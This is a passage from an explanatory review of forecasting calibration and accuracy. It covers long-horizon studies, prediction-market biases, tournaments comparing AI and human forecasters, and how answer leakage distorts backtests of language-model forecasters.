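| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | +2 points | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | +6 points | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | −3 points | 0.06 | 0.09 |
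| Borders | 10 years | 13% | −1 point | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | −3 points | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation and underestimated border change, each by about two points on average, so pooling the two subjects would have hidden both errors. The rise in Brier scores is harder to interpret, because the events also became more common at longer horizons, which makes it harder to score well. At 25 years, the forecasts were still more accurate than the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance, though not by much on borders.

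Specialists were more accurate than other forecasters on nuclear questions but no better on borders. On nuclear questions, specialists had a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. The difference was mostly in discrimination. The two groups' calibration errors (the reliability term of the Brier score) were almost the same, at 0.002 and 0.003, but the specialists' resolution was twice as high, at 0.046 compared with 0.023. At a 25-year horizon, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not.

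A calibration error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, which is impressive for forecasts over such long periods. But 65% of the answers were zero, partly because the scale had no options between zero and 10%. Hundreds of individual forecasts also depended on the same handful of events, because all the nuclear declarations came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a realistic chance of success.

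The same data allow a check on whether people's forecasts at different horizons fit together. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 41\%$$

When forecasters gave 10% or more for the first five years, their longer-range forecasts were usually lower than this formula implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number, but a forecaster who expected the risk to fall over time could reasonably give the same answers.

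### Why distant forecasts can look as accurate as near ones

Public forecasting platforms have far more data, mostly at horizons of less than a year. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, tests accuracy rather than calibration. It compares Brier scores across about 48,000 snapshots of the Metaculus community prediction and 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record and judge their own predictions.

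Across all forecasts, horizon had almost no correlation with Brier score (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Comparing whole questions gave correlations of −0.01 and −0.05, so questions that ran longer had, if anything, slightly more accurate forecasts.

Within individual questions, as expected, each extra day before resolution added about 0.003 to the Brier score on Metaculus and about 0.0025 on PredictionBook questions with at least ten forecasts. Only the direction of these slopes is useful, because extending them much beyond a year would produce Brier scores above 1, the worst possible score.

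The two findings are compatible if long-running questions are easier. Suppose forecasts on month-long questions have an average Brier score of 0.25 a month before resolution and 0.15 on the last day, while forecasts on two-year questions score 0.20 two years before resolution and 0.10 one year before. Both sets improve by 0.10 as resolution approaches. But the forecasts made a year or more ahead average 0.15 and those made within a month average 0.20, so the earlier forecasts look more accurate.

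This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. As niplav suggests, people tend to ask long-range questions about things that change slowly or that scientists model well, such as population and climate, and short-range questions about elections and markets. So even if accuracy stays flat across questions with longer horizons, that doesn't mean a forecaster can predict a given event as accurately two years ahead as two weeks ahead.

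It also can't show the horizon at which forecasts become no better than saying 50%. When niplav fitted curves to estimate that horizon for Metaculus, one curve gave 75 days and another gave 3.6 years. For PredictionBook, the estimates were less than a day and 18 years.

Calibration on the two sites appears to change with horizon. The Metaculus community prediction was well calibrated within a year of resolution, but further out, events happened less often than forecast. PredictionBook had a larger bias towards yes. According to a line fitted to its regular users' forecasts, events given an 80% chance happened about 74% of the time when resolution was less than a year away and about 58% of the time when it was more than five years away, though few forecasts looked that far ahead.

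Some of this tilt may come from measuring horizons to the date a question resolved instead of its scheduled deadline, which leaves the long horizons with too many questions that resolved no.

### Market prices

Prediction markets have enough data to split by subject and horizon at the same time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) does this with 292 million trades on 327,000 yes-or-no contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. It reports a calibration slope for each group of trades, which is above 1 when prices are underconfident and below 1 when they are overconfident. The analysis leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

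These are some of the slopes on Kalshi, by time left before the contract closed:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
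| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

A slope converts a price $p$ into an estimated probability $p^*$. With a slope of 1.83 and no intercept, a political contract trading at 70 cents implies

$$p^* = \frac{0.7^{1.83}}{0.7^{1.83} + 0.3^{1.83}} \approx 82\%$$

By the same formula, a contract at 10 cents implies a probability below 2%. Favorites are underpriced and longshots overpriced, a pattern called the favorite–longshot bias, which researchers first documented in horse-race betting. Weather contracts in their last hour show the opposite bias, with a slope of 0.69, so a price of 90 cents implies a probability of only 82%. Le suggests that traders overreact to the latest weather forecasts.

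The conversion formula leaves out the intercept in Le's regression, so its results may be off. If political prices were also biased towards yes, with an intercept of −0.3, the 70-cent contract would imply a probability of 78% instead of 82%.

To see what drives the differences, Le divided the Kalshi trades into 216 cells by subject, horizon and trade size, and split the variation in their slopes into four components:

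- **Horizon, whatever the subject (30.2%).** The average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month.
- **Subject, whatever the horizon (14.6%).** Politics is more underconfident than average, while weather and entertainment are more overconfident.
- **The combination of subject and horizon (26.0%).** Sports prices, for example, are close to calibrated during the last week before closing and very underconfident more than a month before.
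- **Trade size within each subject (16.5%).** In politics, trades of more than 100 contracts have a slope of 1.74, and single-contract trades have a slope of 1.19.

Together these explain 87.3% of the variance in the slopes, not 87.3% of the markets' errors. Adjusting for the model's 72 parameters, fitted to 216 slopes, lowers the figure to 81%. The combined effect of subject and horizon matters most for anyone correcting prices, because separate adjustments for politics and long horizons would miss it.

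Le concludes that every subject becomes underconfident at long horizons, but entertainment, with a slope of 0.96, is an exception. The Polymarket results are also mixed. Political prices there were underconfident overall, with an average slope of 1.31 compared with 1.64 on Kalshi, but beyond a month the slope was only 1.09, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi. The difference between large and small political trades on Polymarket was too small to distinguish from chance.

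Even a slope for one subject at one horizon can hide errors in opposite directions. Kalshi's political prices look nearly calibrated one to three hours before closing, with a slope of 0.93. Among these, Electoral College contracts had a slope of 1.81, contracts about the Trump administration had a slope of 1.08, and a small set about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that events with higher prices tended to happen less often.

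### What trades can show

The millions of trades provide far fewer independent tests of calibration. Kalshi's political trades involve only 6,609 contracts, and many of those depend on the same elections. If the favorites in a few heavily traded elections happened to win, prices would look underconfident even if they had been reasonable. Polymarket's highest political slope, 1.98, is for trades made two days to a week before closing, and Le thinks it probably reflects a concentration of contracts on the 2024 US election. When Le resampled whole contracts instead of single trades, the 95% interval for the trade-size effect on Kalshi widened from 0.29–0.75 to 0.13–1.29. Resampling by contract still treats two contracts on the same election as independent.

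The slopes also depend on how trades are weighted. Those in the table weight each trade by its number of contracts. If every trade counts equally, the political slope at two days to a week falls by 0.54, to about 1.29, and a 70-cent price implies a probability of 75% instead of 82%. The error is in the same direction but less than half as large.

Prices also reflect the cost of tying up money. Suppose an event has a 97% chance of happening within a year, and traders could earn 5% elsewhere. Buying yes is worthwhile only below about 92 cents, and buying no only when yes costs more than about 97 cents. Between those prices, no one has a reason to trade, so the price can stay anywhere in that range. Prices for unlikely events can stay too high for the same reason. Fees widen the gap. This could account for some of the favorite–longshot bias at long horizons, but a week's interest is far too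 small to explain a political contract trading 12 cents below its estimated probability.

Le's preferred explanation is that committed supporters on both sides place large bets that cancel out, holding prices near 50%. The data don't identify traders, so this remains a guess. A market price is a different benchmark from a superforecaster's judgment because traders may be hedging or backing their own side, and those with more money move the price more. An AI system that beats political prices a week before an election might only be correcting their bias toward 50%, which is much smaller in sports prices at the same horizon.

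## Live tournaments between AI and human forecasters

In a live tournament, everyone forecasts before the event, so no model can have seen the answer in its training data or found it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, argues that tests on past questions do not prove that any bot matches a superforecaster, and recommends live tournaments instead.

Most of the live evidence comes from two competitions. Metaculus runs FutureEval, which compares bots with Pros, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares bots with superforecasters. In 2026 the best AI systems and the humans scored so closely in both competitions that the results don't show which were more accurate. There is much less evidence on calibration, and the most detailed comes from two FutureEval seasons in 2024 and combines all subjects and time horizons.

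### Pros against bots

In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same ones. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could not see these forecasts or discussions and had to submit during the last 90 minutes of the three days, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The bots therefore had slightly fresher news.

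Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer and makes a team of the top ten, so a lucky streak on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to the outcome that occurred. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less.

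| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (inferred from the p-value) |

The Pros' lead in Q2 2025 was far too large to attribute to chance (Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001). A year later, it had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference and 0.784 for the change since spring. The high summer p-value doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because with about six points of uncertainty either way, the data would also fit a moderate lead for either side.

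The spring interval is also about a third as wide as the Q1 2025 interval, with nearly the same number of questions. The two teams' scores on individual questions must have become much more alike, which suggests that their forecasts had too. The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the teams' average scores were nearly equal.

The trend across seasons is less certain than any single season's result because Metaculus kept changing how it chose the Pros' questions. In Q4 2024 their questions were slightly harder than the rest of the bots' questions, in Q1 2025 Metaculus picked them by hand for variety, and in spring 2026 it drew them mostly at random. Wilson and Bash (2025) suggest in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* that the Pros' forecasts could also have improved through practice as a team and better AI research tools, so the human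 benchmark may partly reflect help from AI.

The humans did better in the individual rankings than in the team comparison, which was nearly a tie. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. The teams were probably closer because the Pros could read each other's forecasts before settling on their own, so taking their median added less than taking the median of ten bots that different people built separately. The best spring bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team.

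Parity is also limited to systems built for forecasting. At least one of Metaculus's own standard-prompt bots reached the top ten in every season through Q2 2025, but the best came 14th in the Fall 2025 bot tournament. In spring, the best, which used GPT-5.1, finished 18th of 173. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* similarly reports that, as of May 2026, off-the-shelf models were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd but were still far from that of the Pros.

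### Results by answer format

Metaculus has split the head-to-head scores by answer format since it added multiple-choice and numeric questions in 2025.

| Format | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −8.7 | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

Multiple choice was the bots' worst format every time, which is some evidence that the weakness was real in 2025. The spring figures deserve little weight. If the bots gave the correct outcome 10% and the Pros gave it 60%, that question would score −179, which is enough to move an average over nine questions by 20 points. The numeric score covers 21 questions with continuous answers, and their scores were too irregular for Metaculus to calculate a confidence interval. The platform also rejects numeric forecasts that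 put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the scores exclude the bots' very worst numeric errors.

The spring questions covered 17 subject categories, from elections to space, but Metaculus gives no scores by subject, and 99 questions would have been too few for reliable ones. All the questions resolved within a few months, so the near tie doesn't show how forecasts several years ahead would compare.

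### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament where they compete with the site's ordinary users as well as its best ones. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash compared the bot team with the Cup's human crowd on 27 questions, which were too few for a significance test. The crowd was ahead by 4.8 points. A simple bot running OpenAI's o1 would have placed 25th among 617 human participants.

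A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, and on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer Cup. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* but calls them more like exhibition results than a strict head-to-head test. If the Cup adds up points across questions, as Metaculus's bot tournaments do, an entrant that answers every question has an advantage over people who answer only some. Cup rankings measure accuracy and do not score calibration separately.

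### What the 2024 calibration curves show

Two forecasters can earn nearly the same head-to-head score for different reasons. If every event in a set has a true chance of 50%, someone who says 30% or 70% at random will score about −9 against someone who always says 50%, entirely because of miscalibration. If half the events instead have a true chance of 30% and half have a true chance of 70%, someone who says 50% for every event is perfectly calibrated but will score about −8 against a forecaster who knows each event's true chance.

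For Q3 2024, Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* gives calibration curves for the Pros and the bot team, which was the median of nine bots that season. It sorts each team's forecasts into fifths. The bot team leaned towards yes, and events to which it gave 29% happened 12% of the time. The Pros' curve was closer to perfect calibration. Their lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 2%, and none of those events happened. Their highest fifth averaged 83%, and 72% of those events happened.

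Each fifth probably held only about 25 questions, so the 12% figure has a standard error of around nine points. The bots' 17-point miss is just under two standard errors, but it is more convincing because the rest of their curve also lay below the diagonal.

The bots' forecasts on related questions were also inconsistent. For example, Metaculus asked for the probability that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion, that it would exceed $2 trillion, and that it would fall in between. The last two must add up to the first. On average, the Pros' forecasts for the parts summed to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole, while the bot team's summed to 1.24 times. The frequencies of real events always add up, so the bots can't have been calibrated on both the broad questions and the narrow ones. This is one of the few signs in the live data of a calibration error limited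 to one type of question, and it doesn't depend on how the events turned out.

In the following season, Metaculus found that the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated. The "bot team" was a single bot, pgodzinai, because no larger team had done better on the other questions. Its prompt included statements that the model had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes. These statements may have removed the lean towards yes, but Metaculus did not test the prompt separately.

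The Pros still won on accuracy, and Metaculus credits their discrimination. On average, they gave questions that resolved yes a probability 44 percentage points higher than questions that resolved no. For the bot, the gap was 26 points. When a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, this gap has a simple meaning:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{resolution}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

About a third of the questions resolved yes, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was about 0.22. Even if both had been perfectly calibrated, there would have been a large difference in their Brier scores. The Pros' 44-point gap would imply a score of about 0.12, and the bot's 26-point gap a score of about 0.16.

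The same measure is harder to interpret for Q3, when the gaps were 36 points for the Pros and 21 for the bots, because caution also shrinks the gap. A forecaster who says 30% and 70% instead of 10% and 90% can tell events apart just as well, but the gap is half as large. The Q3 bots stayed closer to 50% than the Pros did, so some of the bots' apparent lack of discrimination may have been underconfidence.

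Single questions are a poor guide to either skill. Metaculus lists the bot's five worst results of Q4, all events that happened after the bot gave them a probability of 23% or less, and calculates that the chance of such a run was less than one in a thousand. But it picked those five after seeing the outcomes, so the calculation is very weak evidence about calibration. One of the bot's best results came from a mistake. Asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, it apparently used a market value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia instead of $3.6 trillion and forecast 3%. The Pros had the right figure and forecast 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, and the bot scored 124 points.

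The spring 2026 analysis reports only accuracy scores, which don't show whether the bots closed the gap through better calibration, better discrimination or both.

Human and AI forecasters seem to have made the same error in live forecasts of AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, that year, and AI has since solved one. One such miss is weak evidence of miscalibration, but errors in the same direction every year are stronger evidence. Some experts Alexander mentions don't think there is a problem.

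### How ForecastBench compares people and models on different questions

Each ForecastBench round has 250 market questions, taken from forecasting platforms, and 250 dataset questions, generated from time series. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public code and data, explains the scoring.

For every market question, the prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Metaculus, by contrast, tries to avoid using questions in its bot tournaments that have close matches on other forecasting sites or in financial markets, so that bots can't do well by copying.

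Because the superforecasters answered only the July 2024 round, FRI has to adjust for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, a market question counts as hard if the market itself did badly on it. The adjusted score is

$$d = \text{forecaster's Brier score} - \text{market's Brier score}$$

On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that have resolved, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so $d = -0.0173$. Lower is better, so they beat the market. To turn this back into a familiar scale, FRI adds $C$, the market's average Brier score over all the questions, and converts the sum to a Brier Index:

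$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + d}\right)$$

In August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had $d = -0.0220$ and an index of 76.6. Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty is estimated statistically from how other forecasters did. The overall score is the simple average of the scores on market and dataset questions, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

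The comparison is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that it does for the average entry, which does best relative to the market on questions where the market is least certain. But the superforecasters' mix of questions didn't give them an advantage from this, and correcting for it improved their score by only 0.0006.

Published index values from different months also aren't comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Newer questions were harder for the market, which raised $C$ by 37% and lowered every index.

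### The parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The one-sided p-value against equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual 0.05 threshold for declaring a difference, though a test can also miss a real difference if it has too little data.

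AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that models may have an advantage over people on these questions because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions as well. By then, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions.

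FRI warns that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, and that the adjustment used to compare them with current models grows less reliable with time. It also cautions that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity between AI and human forecasters than with an AI lead.

These results all measure accuracy. The July announcement doesn't separate reliability from resolution, so equal Brier scores don't show whether the models are as well calibrated as the superforecasters. It also doesn't cover every kind of question. Alexander reports that in an FRI test about a year before he wrote, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these.

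### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after FRI's announcement, challenges the human benchmark, the questions and the source of the models' accuracy. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

It criticizes the benchmark not only for its age but also because the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. In practice, superforecasters discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. The Good Judgment Project's experiments support the view that teams do better. A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), raised the opposite objection, that FRI compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. Both objections are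 right. The human score benefits from combining forecasts but not from discussion, so it doesn't show how well a single superforecaster or a team of them would do.

The complaint about the questions is that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could just as well have come from a database. This blurs FRI's distinction between market and database questions, but it doesn't by itself show that the comparison favors AI.

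The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. An earlier FRI analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment argues that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or just adjust the market price. As outside evidence, it cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

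Good Judgment says its Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market at forecasting the Fed's rate decisions. In September 2025, they kept their probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, but one correct forecast can't show that the market's probability was too low. The Fed normally sets rates only eight times a year, so even the full comparison covers few decisions.

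Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus, where Pros had led "by a large margin" in every competition. That argument is now much weaker, because less than six weeks later Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported the near tie of the spring season.

### Whether anyone beats the market price

The copying objection can be partly tested because ForecastBench records the market's price for every market question. Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing, which limited the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%.

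Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) appear to beat the market. Luck alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries whose scores might plausibly equal the market's. Dominus still thinks it fair to use the uncorrected p-values for these two, because FRI and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the beginning, but less so for Cassi's system, which FRI named because it ranked first on largely the same data.

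The adjusted score's zero point is the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. This is a harder test than Dominus suggests in describing the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown. Where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so an entry could match the price it saw and still lose. A forecaster who submitted the price in the prompt would have had an index of about 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above that index, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

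Ordinary models get most of their accuracy from the market price. FRI runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, their median index was 51.5, barely better than forecasting 50% on every question. With it, the median was 68.1, still lower than if they had repeated the price unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the company Vaticinus, similarly finds that over 25 ForecastBench rounds, frontier models added almost no information to a liquid market's price, while the superforecasters added at least ten times as much in their one round.

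Forecasts can resemble market prices without being copied from them, because a good independent forecast will often be close to a good price. This is especially likely since half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

A system could beat the market price without independent judgment. Some market prices lean systematically towards 50%, as Kalshi's political prices do in the week before a contract closes. A system that had learned to move such prices away from 50% could beat the market through better calibration, without any information that the traders lacked. Dominus measures only accuracy, so Cassi's edge, if it is real, could come from either calibration or independent judgment.

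FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old human forecasts. No results had appeared by early December, and Alexander, writing on November 19, still relied on the July finding. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if the design stays the same. It wants a contest with continual updating, several answer formats and time horizons, and questions that decision-makers have chosen.

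## Calibration by subject in tests on resolved questions

Splitting forecasts by subject takes far more questions than live tournaments provide. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about events whose outcomes they already know, so they can score it on thousands of questions without waiting months for answers. Polymarket alone has more than 600,000 resolved markets to use.

In tests on resolved questions, nobody can be sure the model is really forecasting, because information from after the supposed forecast date can reach it in several ways. Researchers call this leakage. Some kinds of leakage are more common in some subjects than in others, so a model may look better at elections than at technology only because more of the election results leaked.

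### How answers reach the model

A model can learn the answers most directly from its training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, and researchers usually pick questions that resolved after it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that these dates are only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it knew of no meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated their meeting to November 15. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, but developers now replace models so quickly that few questions resolve between a model's release and its replacement, and most of those have short horizons.

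Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly removes the advantage of having seen answers in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only information from before 2023. This closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between questions the models could have seen answered in training and questions they couldn't. The figure was 91% in business but only 33% in politics and geopolitics. They also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which resolved before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate on questions that resolved after both cutoffs.

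Models also remember some subjects better than others. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four recent models on 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024. The models named a remembered outcome for 68–74% of them. Their average Brier score was 0.065 in economics and 0.074 in elections, compared with 0.132 in climate and 0.134 in science and technology. These scores measure memory more than forecasting, and some of the difference between subjects may come from easier questions. Still, a backtest that included such questions would probably overstate the models' forecasting skill most in economics and elections.

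Search can also leak answers to resolved questions. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars on old articles link to new ones. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. For example, a timeline of US-Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

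El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions whose answers Google had exposed. The model's Brier score was 0.242 when it was given only pages without leaks and 0.108 when it was given the leakiest pages. Because they chose these questions for their leaks, the average effect over a whole backtest would be smaller.

Even a search that returns only old pages can leak later information, because today's search engine ranks them. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018, where the results prominently feature the city's Institute of Virology. Wang and colleagues try to prevent leaks through both page content and ranking by using an archive of 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date and a ranking method that uses nothing newer. They add live web pages only after an AI reviewer, which is not shown the question or the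 answer, has checked them for later information. The reviewer withheld 16% of the pages it checked.

Retrieved pages can also contain human forecasts. These don't reveal the outcome, since people could have read them at the time, but a model that copies them can look more skilled than it is. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used a prompt asking models to consult predictions from FiveThirtyEight, Polymarket and Metaculus where they existed. Published odds are plentiful for elections and sports, but there are almost none for food recalls. Copying also brings in the crowd's calibration errors, such as the bias towards 50% that Le found in political market prices.

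Finally, the choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose a backtest built in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. *Pitfalls* finds that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another allow this kind of deduction. Questions written from news reports have a related flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. A question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit suggests that one did, because nobody would have thought to ask it in advance. A small language model from 2021, trained on questions like these and given no news, picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time.

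### What leakage does to the scores

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaky forecast as a blend of the honest forecast $h$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 or 0:

$$p = (1-w)\,h + w\,y$$

The weight $w$ is the strength of the memory. Memory multiplies the forecast's error by $1-w$, so it multiplies the squared error by $(1-w)^2$. With $w = 0.5$, the forecast gets 75% of the improvement in Brier score that perfect memory would bring.

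Leakage can make calibration look worse even as it improves accuracy. Suppose ten events each get a perfectly calibrated forecast of 30% without leakage, and three of them happen. A leak that moves each forecast halfway to the outcome ($w = 0.5$) raises the forecasts to 65% for the three events that happen and lowers them to 15% for the seven that don't. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.0525, but the reliability term rises from 0 to 0.0525 and the forecaster looks badly underconfident, because events given 65% always happen and events given 15% never do. The same leak could make an overconfident model look well calibrated.

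In this model, leakage helps most where the forecast without it would have been far from the outcome and the training data covered the event heavily, as with a surprise election result. The model assumes that leakage always moves the forecast towards the truth, but Bhaskara and colleagues found that AI models sometimes recall the wrong outcome with high confidence.

A common test for leakage compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared older and newer questions for five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers should have been in its training data. Four of the five still did better relative to the crowd on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove leakage, because models legitimately know more about the world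 close to their cutoff. Similar accuracy before and after the cutoff doesn't prove that a backtest is clean either, because leakage on the older questions could offset a real difference.

### Accuracy by subject

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. They removed thinly traded, personal and trivial questions (such as a daily coin flip), leaving 392. They scored four models on 150 of these, 25 in each of six subjects. Each model answered once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets. Each cell below gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, the Brier score and the ECE.

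| Subject | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news | Claude 3.7, no news | Claude 3.7, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84%, 0.14, 0.09 | 84%, 0.13, 0.16 | 84%, 0.12, 0.12 | 80%, 0.15, 0.21 |
| Politics | 64%, 0.21, 0.17 | 72%, 0.18, 0.12 | 68%, 0.22, 0.25 | 64%, 0.26, 0.26 |
| Entertainment | 52%, 0.24, 0.20 | 56%, 0.27, 0.25 | 68%, 0.23, 0.18 | 56%, 0.27, 0.19 |
| Technology | 68%, 0.24, 0.23 | 68%, 0.23, 0.30 | 68%, 0.25, 0.27 | 52%, 0.29, 0.36 |
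| Finance | 56%, 0.26, 0.20 | 60%, 0.23, 0.14 | 44%, 0.31, 0.31 | 56%, 0.31, 0.30 |
| Sports | 52%, 0.28, 0.26 | 56%, 0.23, 0.25 | 48%, 0.28, 0.33 | 60%, 0.22, 0.19 |

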